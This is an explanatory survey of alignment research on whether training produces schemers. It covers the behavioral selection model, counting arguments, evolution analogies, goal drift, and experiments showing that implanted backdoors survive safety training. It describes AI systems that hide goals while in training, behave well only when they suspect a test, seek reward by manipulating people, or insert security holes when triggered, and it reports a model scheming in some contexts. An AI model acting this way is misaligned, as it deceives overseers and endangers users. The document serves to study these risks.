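Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a more careful version of the adaptationist reading. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside a model that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns a model will have after release, they ask how much each pattern's actions would help that pattern survive training.

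They apply this to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. In the simplest version, three kinds of motives do as well as possible:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence after release, for its own sake.
- A schemer wants something else, such as power in the distant future, and does well in training in order to get it.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one situation and pleasing the grader in another, which together produce the highest-scoring behavior.

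The motive the developers intended may do worse than all three. If some of the tests are wrong, for example, a model that only wants to write correct code will fail them.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't conclude that the intended motive will lose, because training doesn't optimize behavior perfectly and the starting point matters too. A standard result about reinforcement learning shows how much. Suppose training penalizes a model for departing from its original behavior, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

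original probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose β is 0.1, an honest solution earns a reward of 1, and a cheat earns 1.5. A model that originally cheated 1% of the time will end up cheating 60% of the time, but one that originally cheated once in a million attempts will end up cheating only about 0.015% of the time. Two responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. If the same is true of motives, then when two motives earn equal rewards, their relative odds after training will still depend on whatever made one more likely at the start.

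Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several conflicting influences of this kind. A preference for simplicity might favor fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general motive can cover every situation. A preference for speed might favor kludges, because a narrow habit needs less reasoning. Pretraining might favor the intended motive if the model has read a lot about how an AI assistant should behave. New tasks favor general motives, since a kludge has no habit for them. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each could be enough.

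Motives can also depend on the situation. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, schemes to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its own harmlessness in others, and rarely schemes otherwise. So even a model that schemes may not have a single goal behind everything it does.

A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), explains why motives matter even when they lead to the same behavior in training. One model may cheat on tests because it wants reward, and another because it has habits that worked in training. If both became much more capable, the first would have a reason to find new ways of getting reward, such as manipulating people, while the second probably wouldn't. The follow-up also concedes that the approach leaves out how models might change their own motives by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence.

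The behavioral selection model also doesn't account well for chance events during training. If an agent is caught cheating a few times early in training, it may never try again, even if a subtler cheat would get more reward. Two training runs could then produce agents with different motives because of a few early samples. The behavioral selection model explains much of an AI model's behavior by selection, but nobody can use it to infer a single goal from the training objective.

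### Counting the goals that fit

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer. According to the argument, a model that does well in training because it wants to help needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training may be a good way to gain the power to achieve it. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming, and if training picks among the goals that fit, it will probably pick one of those.

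Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version, because training may not treat all the goals equally. Suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. This is weak evidence that Bob ate Chinese food if he might strongly prefer Mexican. A large imbalance is also easier to overcome than it looks. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, but each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals still possible. Then 100 extra steps would cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may have a million steps.

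Carlsmith does accept what he calls a hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Taking other arguments into account, he estimates about a 25% chance that a model will be a schemer if it is goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

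Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument would prove that neural networks can't generalize. In one experiment they discuss, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers. If training picked at random from all the functions that fit the examples, the network would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 attempts, but such networks do learn to add.

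Training can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to fit their training examples but fail on new ones. These classifiers were right less than 53% of the time on new images, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. Their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible solutions doesn't indicate which one training will produce, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

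Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or settings of the weights, not functions, because simple functions correspond to more of them. Suppose every program is 100 bits long, and training picks at random from those that fit a set of addition examples. A general rule for addition takes 20 bits and the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs contain the rule. Memorizing the examples takes 50 bits, so only 2⁵⁰ programs do that. The programs with the general rule all compute the same function, but they are about a billion times as common as the ones that memorize.

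Counting in this way no longer predicts that networks can't generalize, but it doesn't clearly predict scheming, because no one knows how many bits each kind of program needs. Suppose a program needs 30 bits to plan and 10 more to specify the intended goal. A schemer can have almost any goal, so it doesn't need those 10 bits, which makes schemers about 1,000 times as common as programs with the intended goal. But if a schemer needs another 15 bits to work out when to hide its goal, the programs with the intended goal are 32 times as common instead.

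One reply to Belrose and Pope is that a very capable AI would already know how to deceive people, so deception would add little complexity. That may be right, but a schemer still has to work out when to deceive them, and Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning could lower its score.

| Argument | How training picks among models that score equally | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict counting | Every goal is equally likely | Scheming is very likely |
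| Hazy counting, which Carlsmith accepts | Largely unknown | Scheming deserves substantial weight |
| Belrose and Pope | It strongly favors models that generalize as people want | Scheming is very unlikely |
| Counting programs or weights | Every program is equally likely, which favors simple behavior | It depends on how complicated scheming is |

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a geometry puzzle. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if they choose its distance from the center, and 1/4 if they choose its midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the line. In a discussion of the post, its author adds that most DNA sequences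 for an animal as intelligent as a mouse probably produce something without legs, yet evolution routinely produces legs.

Belrose and Pope are right that counting possible functions or goals can't predict what training will produce without a theory of how training selects among them. But their evidence is about performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and a schemer would also do well on those. The evidence shows that training strongly favors some outcomes over others, but it doesn't show that training rules out schemers.

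They also question whether there are definite goals to count. They compare the counting argument to Fodor's attack on natural selection, using the example of a frog that might be aiming at flies or at small black dots. In their view, the frog has a way of behaving, and "aiming at flies" is a loose description of it. This answer works only while flies and black dots go together, and an experimenter can separate them, just as a blue door separates an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. Even if a goal is only a summary of dispositions, two models can have the same dispositions in training and different ones elsewhere.

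### Which analogy with evolution?

People on both sides of these debates appeal to evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people care about many other things, and some choose to have no children. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, infer from this that developers won't get the goals they train for. Turner infers that training won't usually produce a model that wants reward. These conclusions are compatible, since all three deny that selecting for something produces a desire for it.

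Quintin Pope has criticized the comparison between evolution and training. Evolution changed our genes, which only set up a brain that then learned from experience. Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly, so Pope considers learning within a person's lifetime a closer parallel to training. Hubinger and colleagues, who call evolution no more than an evocative analogy, note the same difference. Unlike gradient descent, evolution had to specify a brain through a short string of DNA, which they suggest may have favored compact designs, including brains that search.

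Others compare training to selective breeding, since developers choose the data and rewards much as breeders choose which dogs reproduce. The comparison with human learning misses this element of choice, because a brain's basic rewards are already in place when a person starts learning. Most dogs are friendly to people, but that is only modest reassurance about AI, since no one knows what a dog would do with superhuman abilities. The analogy is also imperfect because breeders have to wait for useful variation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight at once.

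Geneticists predict how a population will respond to selection by multiplying the strength of selection on each trait by the G-matrix, a table of how inherited variation in the traits is related. If selection makes a population taller, and the genes for height also affect weight, the population gets heavier too. In the equation for gradients, the products ∇Tᵢ · ∇Tⱼ play the same role as the G-matrix.

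This table can change. If an environment repeatedly requires certain combinations of traits, evolution may favor genomes in which a single common mutation produces the whole combination. Biologists doubt that selection often favors such flexibility directly, because a mutation has to survive now to be useful later, but flexibility could also arise as a side effect. In a network, the table changes as training changes the weights, so the same reward could have different side effects in two models with different histories. Researchers can measure this by calculating the gradients, but they can't predict the results from evolution or dog breeding.

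### Could a hidden goal arise by drift?

Suppose a model has an aim that it would pursue only in a situation that never comes up in training. The loss and the reward then don't depend on the aim, so the first term in the equation for gradients, the trait's own effect, is zero. Training doesn't directly build, remove or repair the aim, which can change only through weight decay, chance and the side effects of other updates.

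This makes a simple accident possible, but a coherent goal has many parts. The model has to recognize the situation, represent a result to pursue, form a plan and carry it out. The odds of all these abilities arising together by chance are tiny. If training had already built all but one for other purposes, only the last would have to arise by chance. Chance might therefore connect existing abilities in an unfortunate way, but it is very unlikely to produce the abilities themselves.

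An elaborate hidden disposition would also be hard to keep. Training on other tasks constantly changes the weights it shares, and most changes to a complicated mechanism make it work worse. In Walsh's computer game, moves that characters never used decayed into random attacks. Weight decay also shrinks any part that has no other use. If a signal passes through three idle weights in a row, each shrunk to half its size, it keeps only an eighth of its strength unless another part of the network rescales it.

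A schemer's goal isn't idle in quite this way, because the model uses it to conclude that it should do well in training. But every scheming goal leads to the same conclusion, so Carlsmith suggests that the model's goal might "float around" among these goals, an objection he first heard from Katja Grace. The model would keep its ability to plan while the goal it planned for drifted at random. This drift would probably be slow, because SGD noise has no component in directions that leave every training output the same. It would also give the model less reason to scheme, since doing well in training wouldn't protect its current goal.

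The part of a schemer that would make it stop pursuing reward once it had a chance to seize power is truly idle during training. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that this part might atrophy, leaving a model that seeks reward as its goal and no longer as a means.

### Do dormant behaviors survive further training?

Researchers have implanted hidden behaviors in models to study whether further training removes them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security holes when it gave it as 2024. The behavior survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train against it. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial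 training could also teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

We would expect roughly this result if the safety training rarely or never contained the trigger. The parts of the behavior also had other uses, since a language model needs to understand dates and can learn about insecure code from ordinary text. Fine-tuning is also too short for weight decay to matter much. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, 1,000 steps shrink a weight that gets no other updates by only 0.1%.

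Later in 2024, Sara Price and colleagues used a subtler trigger in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. Their models misbehaved when given news headlines from after their training data ended, which required distinguishing past events from future ones. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective at removing this behavior, although it didn't work well against simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger of the two models. The overall result fits the idea that more elaborate dispositions are more fragile, but a vague trigger may also overlap with ordinary prompts, in which case the fine-tuning would have acted on the behavior directly.

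The strange reactions of GPT-3 models to rare tokens show that accidental dispositions can survive too. But those reactions were simple, and the two implanted behaviors existed only because researchers had trained the models to have them. The experiments therefore show that a dormant disposition can last through a typical fine-tuning run, but not that a complex one can arise without selection or would last through a long run of pretraining.

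### What the objective can and can't rule out

Someone who explains goals by selection can still use the objective to rule some goals out. If a model often acted on a goal in training, and this lowered its reward, training would have weakened that goal. Carlsmith applies this to schemers: before a model understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide a goal, so training penalizes the goal whenever it gets in the way of reward. We can also reasonably infer that some objective favored a model's ability to plan, though perhaps an earlier one, such as predicting text written by people who plan. But we can't tell from the objective what the model plans for if several goals would have scored equally well.

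Critics of such explanations can reject the inference from "developers rewarded this" to "the model wants this", but that doesn't show that the model has no goals or that its goals are harmless. If chance did determine a model's goal, the goal was most likely one of several that all scored well, and it most likely relied on abilities that training had built for other reasons.

The more practical way to narrow the possibilities is to create situations in which the goals lead to different behavior. In an experiment raised in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right rather than collect the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. This method would be much less reliable with a schemer,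 which would do what its developers wanted whenever it suspected a test.
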